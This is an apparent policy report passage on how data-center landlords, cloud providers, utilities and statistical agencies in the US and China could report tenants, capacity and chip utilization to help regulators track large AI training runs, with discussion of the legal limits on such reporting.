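For Denton, Core Scientific would name CoreWeave, and CoreWeave would identify its own customers. Landlords would therefore mostly not repeat the names that cloud companies report. Duplication would occur where one company is both landlord and cloud provider. If Microsoft rented out its own computers in its own building, one filing could cover the site and the customers. Capacity could also be reported twice if a rule like the one for large clusters were in force, but an official could use one figure to check the other.

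Tenants' names would be most useful for finding cloud companies that had not filed. Suppose a regulator holds filings from 30 providers and sees from landlords' reports that another company leases 40 MW, enough for about 17,000 B200s. That company might be a cloud provider that ignored the rule, or it might be a bank or a developer using its own chips, neither of which would have to file as a provider. The regulator would have to ask which it is, but without the landlord's report it would not have known to ask.

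The same comparison would be much less effective against a provider that filed but left out a customer. Neither Egan and Heim's scheme nor the Commerce proposal would require providers to report their total number of chips. A provider with 40 MW could declare one customer with 6,000 chips and omit the other 11,000, and officials could not tell whether those were idle, rented to customers below the threshold, or hidden. If providers had to report their total capacity at each address, officials could check that figure against the lease.

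In longer rental chains, both reports can fail to identify the end user. If CoreWeave rented chips to a hyperscaler that resold access to a developer, only the hyperscaler's records would contain the developer. A developer could also rent through a shell company or use a partner's account. Ownership checks make it harder to use a shell company, but they do little to detect the use of a partner's account, because the account holder is a real company with real owners.

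### Business records and private content

Cloud customers might argue that reporting about them violates their privacy. Lu (2025) examines this argument under the US Constitution in *Compute Monitoring*. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and a search occurs when the government intrudes on a person's reasonable expectation of privacy.

Lu distinguishes between records that a provider needs to run its business, such as names, payment details and hours of computing, and the content that customers keep on its machines. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect the privacy of the numbers a caller dialed, because he had voluntarily given them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing use the same way.

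Training data and models are different, in Lu's view. The court has become more protective of digital information, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it declined to apply its reasoning about phone numbers to records of where a cell phone had been. A cloud customer's claim to privacy is also supported if it encrypts its data and keeps the key, because it has taken active steps to keep others out.

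A tenant list is on the business side of this line. The landlord needs the tenant's name, reserved power and monthly energy use for billing. The landlord also has no content to hand over, so a rule for landlords would avoid the hardest constitutional question about cloud companies.

Some scholars would give customers less protection than Lu does. Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, which makes it harder to understand but creates no right to stop the government from trying to decipher it. Lu, drawing on other commentators, responds that a secret key keeps people from reading a message in a way that a foreign language does not. Courts also disagree about whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service. These disagreements matter little for a tenant list, since Kerr and Lu would both allow the government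 to collect basic business records.

The landlord has a stronger objection because it owns the records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel could not have the demand reviewed before facing a penalty. In 2019, a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb to hand over data on its hosts every month. But in 1974, the Supreme Court upheld the law that requires banks to report large cash transactions. A rule that covered only a few facts about very large tenants and let landlords contest a demand would look more like the banking law than the other two.

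Courts would also consider whether a provider was searching on the government's behalf, because the Fourth Amendment can apply in that case but does not restrict a private company acting for its own reasons. Lu thinks the January 2024 proposal avoided this problem because providers only had to report what they knew and did not have to monitor customers. That reading is a little generous, since providers would have had to describe the tools they used to detect large training runs on the proposed annual form, and might reasonably have concluded that they were expected to have such tools.

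Lu raises a separate problem under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually allow rules that require companies to disclose plain facts. They might not allow a rule that made a cloud company judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously, or write software to break its own encryption. A landlord can report a number of megawatts as a plain fact but would have to guess whether a tenant is training a frontier model, so a regulator has legal as well as practical reasons not to ask landlords about training.

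Detailed power readings are the one kind of landlord data that might count as more than a business record. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that using a thermal camera to detect activity inside a home was a search. In 2018, a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to an Illinois city that recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes. The court held that this was a search but a reasonable one, because the city was running a utility and not looking for crimes. Businesses generally get less protection than homes, and a monthly total reveals little. But reading a meter twice a second to find out whether a tenant was training a model would have no billing purpose, and the tenant could argue that the government was using the meter to look inside the machines.

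## The US energy survey and bills to disclose data-center users

Neither of Commerce's proposals would have made landlords report their tenants. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles the government's energy statistics, comes closest of any US agency to questioning landlords. It wants to know how much electricity data centers use, and in November 2026 it proposed an annual survey of every US data center above a fairly low size threshold. The survey would probably not ask who the tenants are, and a confidentiality law would stop the EIA from giving a site's answers to an AI regulator. Some bills and proposals would make more users' names public.

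### Early attempts

The EIA first tried to survey data centers in 2018, as part of its survey of energy use in commercial buildings. It sampled 20 private data centers and 30 colocation sites. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that the agency could not publish valid statistics on data centers without the industry's cooperation and a high-quality "frame", the list from which a survey draws its sample. If the list is incomplete, statisticians can't tell how many buildings each answer represents. The European Commission's consultants had the same problem when no EU country could supply a full count of its data centers.

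The 2018 buildings survey was voluntary, but a follow-up survey of the buildings' energy suppliers was compulsory. EIA's *2018 CBECS Supporting Statement A* (2019) explains that the follow-up collected monthly energy use and spending. More than 90% of the electricity and natural gas suppliers responded, according to the EIA's account of the survey's methods. An agency that gets no answer from a landlord could therefore ask the electric utility, at least for the building's total electricity use.

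The EIA tried again in February 2024, when it began surveying cryptocurrency miners under an emergency authorization from the White House budget office. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued because the survey had not gone through a full review and because, it said, some questions covered proprietary data. Utility Dive reported that the EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

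Several landlords that now rent buildings to AI companies, including Core Scientific, TeraWulf and Cipher, began as bitcoin miners, so the industry knows that a lawsuit can stop an EIA survey. The EIA can address the complaint about procedure by holding a normal public consultation, as it is now doing. The complaint about proprietary data could come up again if the EIA asked landlords about their tenants.

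### The 2026 pilots

On March 25, 2026, the EIA launched three voluntary pilot surveys, online in Texas and Washington state and through interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies operating data centers in those places (EIA, 2026). Each company would report on at least one of its sites in the region.

That is enough to test a questionnaire, but it would not show how much capacity a company has. An operator with ten buildings in Northern Virginia could describe only one of them.

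The same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked the EIA for a mandatory annual survey. In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office, they asked for data on the energy use of AI servers, separate from that of general cloud computing. They wanted the data partly to check whether seven technology companies were keeping their March 4 promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new electricity supply they needed.

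To check that promise, an official would need to know which company's computers used the power. If one of the seven leased a hall from a wholesale provider, a survey that named only the landlord would not link the hall's electricity to the tenant.

Tristan Abbey, the EIA's administrator, replied on April 9 that the agency planned a compulsory survey but needed the pilots to find out which questions would produce good data. Abbey's letter, from the EIA (2026), lists the topics:

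- annual electricity consumption and power generated on site;
- the type of data center, its floor area and the year it was built;
- PUE and "server metrics";
- cooling systems and core infrastructure.

The list has no entry for tenants or leased capacity. Depending on the wording, "server metrics" could mean the number of servers, their power rating or how busy they are. A colocation landlord would have trouble reporting any of these without its tenants' help. Each company would get only some of the questions, depending on the site's location, so landlords in some regions may not have received the server questions during the pilots.

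The EIA asked for the first answers by May and planned to survey at least three more states in a second round, finishing both rounds by September 30. In late November, Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results. The results could show how many colocation operators answered the server questions and how many left them blank, which would be the best American evidence yet on what landlords know.

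### Form EIA-872

The EIA published its proposal for the national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27. The form would go to every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. The first survey would run in 2027 and cover 2026. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House budget office.

The threshold is low by the standards of AI training. One megawatt can run about 425 B200s, which would take about 150 days to perform 10^25 operations and about four years to perform 10^26. A developer could still split its chips among sites below the threshold, but it would need dozens of sites to match one large cluster.

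Design capacity is also a more practical basis for the threshold than the EU's installed IT power, because a landlord knows it without asking tenants. A half-empty building with a design capacity above 1 MW would still have to file, and a tenant could not bring the building below the threshold by refusing to list its machines.

According to the notice, the form would collect "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics", but Voltgrid News reports that the notice lists no questions. Utilization, at least in the sense of power drawn, could count as an operational characteristic, and the number of servers as a physical one. A tenant's name fits neither description well, although the EIA might ask how many tenants a building has to classify it.

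The EIA's workload estimate also suggests that it does not expect landlords to investigate their tenants. It expects 1,400 responses a year, taking 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each. A retail operator with 50 tenants that spent all of that time on them would have about ten minutes for each. BIS estimated about 333 hours a year for each company in its cluster proposal. Agencies often underestimate how long responses take, so the estimate is only weak evidence of what the survey will ask.

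The notice also does not say whether companies would have to answer the survey. Abbey's April letter suggests that they would. This matters for leases as well as response rates. If the survey were voluntary, a landlord reporting how much capacity each tenant had reserved could not rely on the usual lease exception for disclosures required by law.

### Who would file for a leased building

Colocation and hyperscale sites held 74% of US servers in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the EIA can't treat leased buildings as a special case. But the EIA's definition of a data center doesn't specify who files for those buildings.

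For the pilots, the EIA defined a data-center facility as a dedicated building, or a "delineated portion" of one, that mainly houses servers and related equipment, including power, cooling and network systems. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, the new form uses a similar definition that also covers a campus whose buildings share power and cooling.

At Denton, Core Scientific is the obvious company to file because it runs the power and cooling for the whole site. But a hall full of CoreWeave's machines is also a delineated portion of a building, and CoreWeave could reasonably say it operates the computers there. The EIA could count the same electricity twice if both companies filed, or receive no report if each assumed the other would file.

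A wholesale building with several tenants raises a further problem. If four tenants each leased a 25 MW hall, one form from the landlord would show a 100 MW data center, while forms from the tenants would show four medium-sized ones. The total energy would be the same, but the EIA would learn how the capacity was divided only from the tenants' forms.

The agency has dealt with a similar arrangement in strip malls. Its 2018 survey used separate forms for the manager and for a sample of the shops, and it collected energy data for individual shops instead of the whole building. It could do the same for data centers, with the landlord reporting on the building and its meters on one form and each large tenant reporting on its servers on another. Uptime Institute's proposal for Europe divides reporting in a similar way. Both approaches would leave out the customers of GPU clouds.

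Data-center tenants can be harder to survey than shops in a strip mall. A shop often buys its own electricity, so the utility can check the shop's answer. A colocation tenant usually gets its power through the landlord, which would have to supply readings for each hall. An interviewer can also walk into a strip mall and see which shops are there, but a data-center tenant may have no sign on the door.

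### Statistical confidentiality

The EIA would publish only totals and averages from the form, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. This law applies when a federal agency promises companies that it will use their answers only for statistics. The agency may then describe groups of respondents, but it may not disclose an identifiable answer for a non-statistical purpose without the respondent's informed consent.

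The Act expressly counts regulation and law enforcement as nonstatistical purposes. The EIA would therefore have to refuse if an AI regulator asked for Core Scientific's form to question CoreWeave, or if a security agency asked for it to look for an undeclared training run. The Act also exempts identifiable answers from freedom-of-information requests, and an official who willfully discloses one can face up to five years in prison.

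The 2018 Act specifically says that the EIA cannot use older energy laws to disclose data for nonstatistical purposes if it collected the data under the Act's promise of confidentiality. Those laws otherwise let the agency share company data with the rest of the Energy Department and other parts of government.

The same restriction defeats Warren and Hawley's aim of checking whether the seven companies keep their promise on electricity. An official could use the totals to see whether data centers as a group were straining the grid, but could not use one company's confidential form to show that the company had broken the promise.

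Consent is one lawful route. The respondent would probably be the landlord, so its consent would satisfy the Act even if the tenant objected. The tenant could then argue that the landlord had broken the lease, because the law did not require the landlord to consent.

The regulator could also ask the EIA for statistics, such as the number of sites above 100 MW in each state. These would help it judge how many landlords a reporting rule would affect, but they would be least informative about the largest sites. If a state's ten data centers used 1,500 GWh a year and one of them used 1,200 GWh, an average of 137 MW, anyone who knew roughly what the other nine used could estimate the largest site's consumption from the state total. Statistical agencies normally withhold a total in this situation, so the statistics could omit the whole state's figure because of the one site most likely to house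 a frontier training run.

The promise protects only the form, not the underlying facts, so a regulator with its own legal power could ask the landlord the same questions directly, as BIS could under the Defense Production Act. The EIA's published questionnaire and the response rates would still save the regulator some work by showing which questions landlords can answer.

Congress could instead tell the EIA to collect the data without promising confidentiality. The agency already does this for power plants through Form EIA-860, which covers each large generator in the country. It publishes the plant's name, location, owner and capacity, along with each company's share when several own a generator. A similar form for data centers could list each major tenant's share of a building, though the tenants' objections to publication would then apply in full.

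### Lists kept by electric utilities

Other US measures would collect information from companies that sell power to data centers. 商傳媒 reports that on December 1 Congress passed a bipartisan bill on affordability and jobs that requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, on which utilities report their sales and customers each year. It also reports that federal energy regulators have approved a proposal under which utilities would add customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. That threshold applies in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States.

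Fifty megawatts can run about 21,000 B200s, enough for 10^26 operations in 30 days. A register with a 50-megawatt threshold would therefore cover the largest training sites, although a developer willing to take longer could train with much less power.

A register of this kind would name whoever buys the power, so it would list the landlord if the landlord holds the utility account. If CoreWeave used its right to take over the utility contract at Ellendale, the register would switch to CoreWeave's name. The site would then appear to have a new user, even though the same company's chips were running in the same halls.

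The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability rules for the grid, has also proposed standards for computing loads. According to 商傳媒, the standards would apply to data centers of at least 50 MW that connect at more than 100 kilovolts. Because the standards are meant to keep the grid stable, they would give officials another way to find large sites but little reason to ask what the computers are doing.

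Utility lists have a strong advantage over a landlord survey because the utility has no stake in how a tenant uses its chips and already measures the electricity it sells. An agency could compare the list with the landlords' forms and ask about any 50 MW customer that had not filed. The comparison would also help build the survey frame that the EIA lacked in 2018. If the forms were collected under the 2018 Act, though, the EIA would have to make the comparison itself and could use the result only to improve its statistics.

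### Ownership and nondisclosure agreements

Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act on October 29, 2026. The bill would have the EIA collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026). Operators would disclose who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses, and any costs of supplying it that could fall on other utility customers.

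The name of a data center's owner does not identify its tenants. At Denton, the owner, Core Scientific, has already told investors about its contract with CoreWeave. The bill would tell the public more about a privately held site, whose owner may not be publicly known, but Edwards mentions no duty to name tenants or to say how much capacity each has.

Companies would also have to say whether a facility's owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. Developers use these agreements while they negotiate over land, power or tax breaks, often before the public knows which company a project is for. A county official may therefore know the likely tenant but be unable to tell residents.

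The disclosure would show that an agreement exists but not what information it keeps secret. A "yes" might mean that a hyperscaler has chosen the site, or only that the developer wants to keep land prices down. The answer would be most useful to a federal regulator as a lead, because it would identify local governments that might know more than their public files contain.

The penalties are large enough to change a landlord's behavior. A company that failed to report, or gave incomplete or misleading information, could be fined up to $1 million a day. At the Ellendale price of about $156 per kilowatt per month, a tenant with 100 MW pays roughly $510,000 a day in rent. If a landlord obeyed such a tenant's instruction to report nothing, as some in Europe seem to have done, it could be fined about twice that rent. The maximum fine would exceed the rent for any tenant below about 195 MW.

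The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. It will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027, and Vindman or another member would then have to reintroduce it.

### Asking for training and inference separately

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require more technical detail. Its *Information is Power* (2026) proposes compulsory EIA reporting that breaks down each facility's electricity use between IT equipment, cooling and power delivery, and also between AI training and inference. ARI argues that researchers have had to work from poor data, and cites estimates of the energy used per chatbot query that range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

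A landlord could supply the first part of this from its own meters. For the second, a landlord such as Core Scientific would have to ask its tenant, CoreWeave, which might have to ask its own customer. The form would also need a rule for classifying reinforcement learning. Otherwise, one company might count it as training and another as inference, and a national total would mix the two.

If Congress required companies to report the workloads they run, ARI's proposal would give an AI regulator information that no landlord can provide. Making the facility's operator responsible for all the reporting would repeat the EU's mistake of asking landlords for figures that their tenants don't have to give them.

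### Naming the end user before there is one

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, has proposed naming the end users of data centers. In principle, this would provide information that every landlord's report leaves out. At Denton, for example, the public would learn whether OpenAI really is the company using CoreWeave's chips.

But many projects seek permits before they have a tenant, let alone an end user. A wholesale provider may need land, permission to build and a promise of power before a tenant will sign. Some of these projects are speculative and will never be built. Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that utilities and states are trying to screen them out, partly with special terms for very large electricity customers. Public opposition, changing state policies and the way utilities make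 money make this harder.

A rule that refused permits to projects without a named end user would discourage speculation. It would also favor hyperscalers, which can name themselves, over wholesale providers that build first and find tenants later. A developer might respond by naming a company that had shown interest but signed nothing, leaving officials with a false entry instead of a blank one.

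Even a blank tenant field can be informative. Suppose a developer applies for 300 MW in each of three counties because it hopes to win one large tenant. The applications add up to 900 MW, but at most one of the sites will be built. If the developer reports no signed tenant in all three, officials know not to treat the full 900 MW as planned AI capacity. If it names the same prospective tenant in all three, anyone who compares the applications can see the duplication.

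A workable rule would let the developer leave the tenant's name blank on the application and supply it later. The rule could require the name when the lease is signed, but the tenant might object that this would reveal its expansion plans. For an AI regulator, a better deadline is the day the hall gets power, because no training can happen there before then. CoreWeave signed its August 2025 lease at Ellendale while the landlord still had delivery dates to meet, so this rule would have identified the tenant without delaying the permit.

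Even then, the name would soon go out of date. A GPU cloud can move a customer to another site, or give the same chips to a different customer, without changing its lease. It may also have hundreds of customers in one building, most of them irrelevant to frontier training. The rule would need a minimum size, such as 10 MW of chips assigned to one customer, and a deadline for reporting changes.

The GPU cloud would have to report its large customers, either to the landlord or directly to the government, and a cloud company that resold the capacity would have to do the same. Reporting directly to the government would be simpler, and the GPU cloud would not have to show its customer list to the landlord, with whom it negotiates rent.

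## China's monitoring of idle computing capacity

In November 2025, the city of Xiamen's computing dispatch platform (厦门市算力调度服务平台, 2025) specified how computing centers should send it their customers' names and hourly chip use every day. The specification covers more utilization data than any of the European or American rules. It is part of a national effort to find and sell idle computing capacity. Although its aim is economic, an AI regulator would want much of the same data.

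The effort followed a building boom that began in 2022. Local governments and investors put up data centers without checking whether anyone would rent them, and by mid-2025 there was a glut, Reuters (2025) reported. More than 100 projects had fallen through in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) was working with three state telecom companies on a network to sell the surplus, but it first had to locate it.

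### Who counts the computers, and who has to answer

MIIT began its monitoring with a census of computing centers. Shanghai's economic commission passed on the ministry's instructions in January 2025 (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). Every center with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kW had a week to register on the China Computing Power Platform, a national database. That threshold is equivalent to 250 kW, half the EU's and a quarter of the one in the planned US energy survey.

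Within months, MIIT ran a second census, this time with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and the National Data Administration. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025) asked telecom operators, cloud companies and owners of computing infrastructure to describe their sites as of March 31, including those under construction or planned. They had to report the number of chips, the share made in China, the number of racks and the share of racks with equipment in them. The notice does not list chip utilization, though its "operations" heading could include it.

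It is hard to say how compulsory this reporting was. The second Shanghai notice made companies responsible for their figures, barred most later corrections and stated that people would be held accountable for bad data. The first only asked companies to register and mentioned no penalty. China's Statistics Law obliges companies to answer official surveys and forbids officials to use identifiable answers for other purposes, according to the National Data Administration (国家数据局) in its rules for a different survey, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025). But the first Shanghai notice cites only an MIIT instruction, so it is unclear whether the duty or the protection applied.

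In January 2026, MIIT ordered a switch to automated monitoring. The platform was to collect data automatically from all 31 provincial-level regions and from "key computing companies" by the end of the year, with checks on data quality (王 and 孙 (2026), in *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*). In September, ahead of the deadline, the ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced that all 31 regional platforms were connected (周 (2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, for the state news agency Xinhua). Only ten had been connected in August 2025. Press reports of the announcement don't mention how many key companies had joined, and MIIT has until the end of December to connect the rest.

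China built a register of sites before it tried to measure how much they were used, which neither the European Commission nor the EIA managed to do. But nobody has published the response rate, so outsiders can't tell how complete the register is.

The register may also have raised China's reported total by including older capacity that officials had not counted before. China had 2,185 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) of AI computing in June 2026, measured at 16-bit precision, according to 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). That was 177% more than a year earlier, which implies about 790 exaflops in June 2025. Companies installed a lot of chips in that year, but some of the increase could come from the newly counted capacity.

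The National Data Administration has a separate monitoring and dispatch platform, still described as a trial. In late August it covered 1,450 exaflops, according to 东方财富网's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the June total. The two platforms presumably cover many of the same chips, so adding their figures together would count those chips twice.

In September, China's cabinet called for stronger monitoring and dispatch of computing. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, published the same month, MIIT promises to extend automated monitoring while the country's AI computing grows to 9,800 exaflops, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

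### Utilization rates from 5% to 100%

The September announcement included a national total for capacity but no national utilization rate. The published rates come from other sources, several of which have commercial interests. 王 and 杨 (2026), in *九章云极董事长方磊：从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺*, interviewed Fang Lei, chairman of a company that rents out AI computing by the amount consumed. *织就算力一张网* (2026) uses a figure from an executive at a company that runs part of the national supercomputing network, and 环球网 reported an earlier claim about the same network. 邵 (2026), in *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐*, quoted the director of a single center. The lowest figure, reported in The Star's *Tech war* (2024), comes from the State Information Center, a government research body.

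| Date | Rate | What it describes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Under 5% | CPU use on privately held servers | The Star |
| 2024 | Up 40% on average | "Resource utilization" at centers that joined the supercomputing network | 环球网 |
| July 2025 | 20% to 30% | Utilization of data centers, undefined, from four unnamed sources | Reuters |
| June 2026 | Rarely above 20% | GPU use by an ordinary customer in one line of business | 王 and 杨 |
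| July 2026 | From under 50% to full | "Resource utilization" across the supercomputing network | *织就算力一张网* |
| October 2026 | Nearly 100% | "Computing utilization" at the Weiqiao Guoke center | 邵 |

Demand has certainly grown, but the table's figures can't establish a shift from glut to shortage because they measure different things. The first covers ordinary processors, not AI chips. The 40% rise could be relative, such as from 50% to 70%, or in percentage points, such as from 50% to 90%. Fang's figure and the director's could both be accurate in the same week, since a center can rent out every chip to customers who leave them idle most of the time.

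These rates can differ widely. In a hypothetical center with 1,000 racks, 600 racks hold a total of 6,000 chips. Customers rent 4,800 of the chips and use each one a quarter of the time. So 40% of the racks are empty, 20% of the chips are unsold, and the chips are idle 80% of the time on average. If the owner fills the other 400 racks with 4,000 more chips that nobody rents, an official who looked only at racks would conclude that the problem had gone away, because none would be empty. But 52% of the chips would be unsold, and the chips would be idle 88% of the time on average.

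The number of racks is a poor measure of AI computing capacity. 邵 gives the national total as 15.56 million standard racks in use, which would draw about 39 GW at 2.5 kW each. Supplying 2,185 exaflops would take about 2.2 million H100s, which would need only about 3 GW. Chinese chips generally need more power for the same speed, but most of the racks must still hold something other than AI chips.

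Xiamen's specification shows how easily the terms can be confused. It uses two Chinese words, *shiyonglü* and *liyonglü*, that both translate as "utilization rate". The first means the share of capacity that the center has allocated to customers, so a center that rents out half its chips reports 50% even if none of them is running. The second is an hourly figure for each customer's GPUs, presumably the share of time they are busy. A third field, called "computing usage", is the amount the customer rents.

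The choice of measure depends on the officials' goal. To resell spare capacity, they need to know how much is unsold, because a center can't resell a chip that a customer has rented and left idle. Fang's company addresses this by charging for consumption, in units equal to 312 trillion operations per second for one hour, or about 1.1 × 10^18 operations. If its meters count operations actually performed, its bills would be a form of compute accounting, and a run of 10^26 operations would appear on them as about 89 million units.

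### Identifiers for computing resources

MIIT also wants to give computing resources standard codes so that a buyer in one city can find and use chips in another. Under its May 2025 action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, the codes would show each resource's owner, industry, location, type and specifications. MIIT aims to have a fairly complete system of codes and rules by the end of 2026 and to connect most of the country's "public" computing by 2028.

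Under a later plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a supplier registers with a regional service center, receives a unique code and files it with a national node. The regional system then connects to the supplier's computers through a standard interface and searches them when a buyer asks for capacity. Gateways that read the codes collect live data on the computers, dispatching and applications, which the region sends to the national node. Companies build the marketplace, while the provincial communications regulator runs the codes and the monitoring. MIIT has approved 17 regional nodes.

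The code identifies the owner of the computers, not the user. If Denton were in China, the code would identify CoreWeave. A customer that bought capacity through the marketplace would leave a record there, but one that signed a contract directly with CoreWeave might not.

Private companies take part, at least with the computers they rent to others. The action plan doesn't define "public" computing, but it aims to connect the public computing of China's leading computing companies, so "public" can't mean state-owned. The system probably excludes clusters that developers keep for their own models and landlords that rent out empty data halls. The later plan lists data-center service providers among the suppliers, but only as companies that provide computing, and these landlords have none to register.

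Joining a platform can be voluntary. 上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局 (2026) invited suppliers to apply to the city's platforms and required those that joined to report the type and scale of their computing. An owner that uses all its chips itself has no reason to apply, because it has no computing to sell.

The censuses have broader coverage because they include sites above a certain size whether or not the owner has anything to sell. But leased buildings raise the same problem as in the EIA's survey. Shanghai addressed its second census to both infrastructure companies and cloud companies, so a leased hall could have been counted twice or missed.

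### Reasons to misreport

The NDRC planned to approve new data centers only if they had a contract to sell their computing power and met a minimum utilization rate, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Such a rule would reward developers for exaggerating demand, and the local officials who would check the figures may themselves have backed the projects.

Subsidies create a similar temptation. Xiamen offers to refund up to 50% of a company's spending on eligible AI computing if the company spends at least 50,000 yuan a year, from a fund of up to 50 million yuan (厦门市人民政府办公厅 (2024)). A center could sign a 1 million yuan contract with a friendly company that never runs a program. The company could then claim up to 500,000 yuan, subject to an annual limit, and the center could count the chips as sold. This example is hypothetical, not a reported case of fraud. Hourly GPU readings would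 help expose such an arrangement.

Some owners would rather underreport. Xiamen's government asks for the brand and model of every AI chip, and the national census included a question on the share made in China. A company that had obtained Nvidia chips in breach of US export controls would have good reason not to report them.

Automated collection removes typing errors and makes it harder to invent a figure at the end of the year. The readings still come from the center's own systems, so they aren't independent. Xiamen requires centers to encrypt and sign each report, which shows who sent it and that nobody changed it on the way, but a center could still sign a false reading.

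China's national total adds up different chips by their speed with 16-bit numbers, which avoids the EU's mistake of combining incompatible units. Xiamen's specification requires one peak speed per chip but doesn't name a number format, and if a chip has a range of speeds, centers must enter the highest. A center with Nvidia H200s could therefore double its reported capacity by entering their 8-bit speed instead of their 16-bit speed.

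A correct total can still exaggerate how much computing capacity a developer could use. Many centers mix Nvidia chips with Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend, which need different software. A hall with one exaflop of each counts as two exaflops, but a developer would struggle to train one model on both. MIIT's action plan supports work on training across mixed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. In April 2026, 中国信息通信研究院's *智能算力服务研究报告* still described the mix of hardware across regions as a constraint on the industry.

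### What the data could reveal about AI developers

According to 刘 in *中国工信部解读缘何力推算力互联互通*, MIIT's stated aims are to raise low utilization, connect different kinds of hardware and match buyers with sellers. The action plan mentions training large models only as a service to sell and a technology to support. Neither the plan nor the Xiamen specification proposes using the data to find frontier training runs.

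Xiamen's data could nevertheless help with that. Each entry gives a customer's name, official company code and industry, and how much Chinese and Nvidia computing it rents. For every hour of the day, the center reports how heavily the customer used its GPUs, their memory and the network. It also sends the contract files and the contract's price, dates and purpose. Most of this information is available to a GPU cloud but not to a landlord.

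An official could start by sorting customers by size. To perform 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% of peak, a customer would need about 3,200 petaflops. The specification's sample customers rent 100 petaflops each and would need almost eight years. The official could ignore customers like these and look for any large one whose chips were busy day and night for weeks. The company code would let the official add up one customer's computing across several centers, or across several cities if the cities shared their data.

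The stated purpose of the contract would be less useful because centers choose it from 13 categories, such as smart manufacturing, smart healthcare and smart oceans, and none of them is AI development. The official would have to rely on the free-text description or read the contract.

The specification doesn't show how many centers send the data, or whether any other city asks for as much. It covers only the center's own customers, so it would miss anyone who rented from a reseller. It also labels every pool of computing as "public", which suggests that it doesn't cover private clusters. When Fang described how little customers use their GPUs, he made an exception for developers of foundation models, and the largest of those developers are the companies most likely to have their own clusters.
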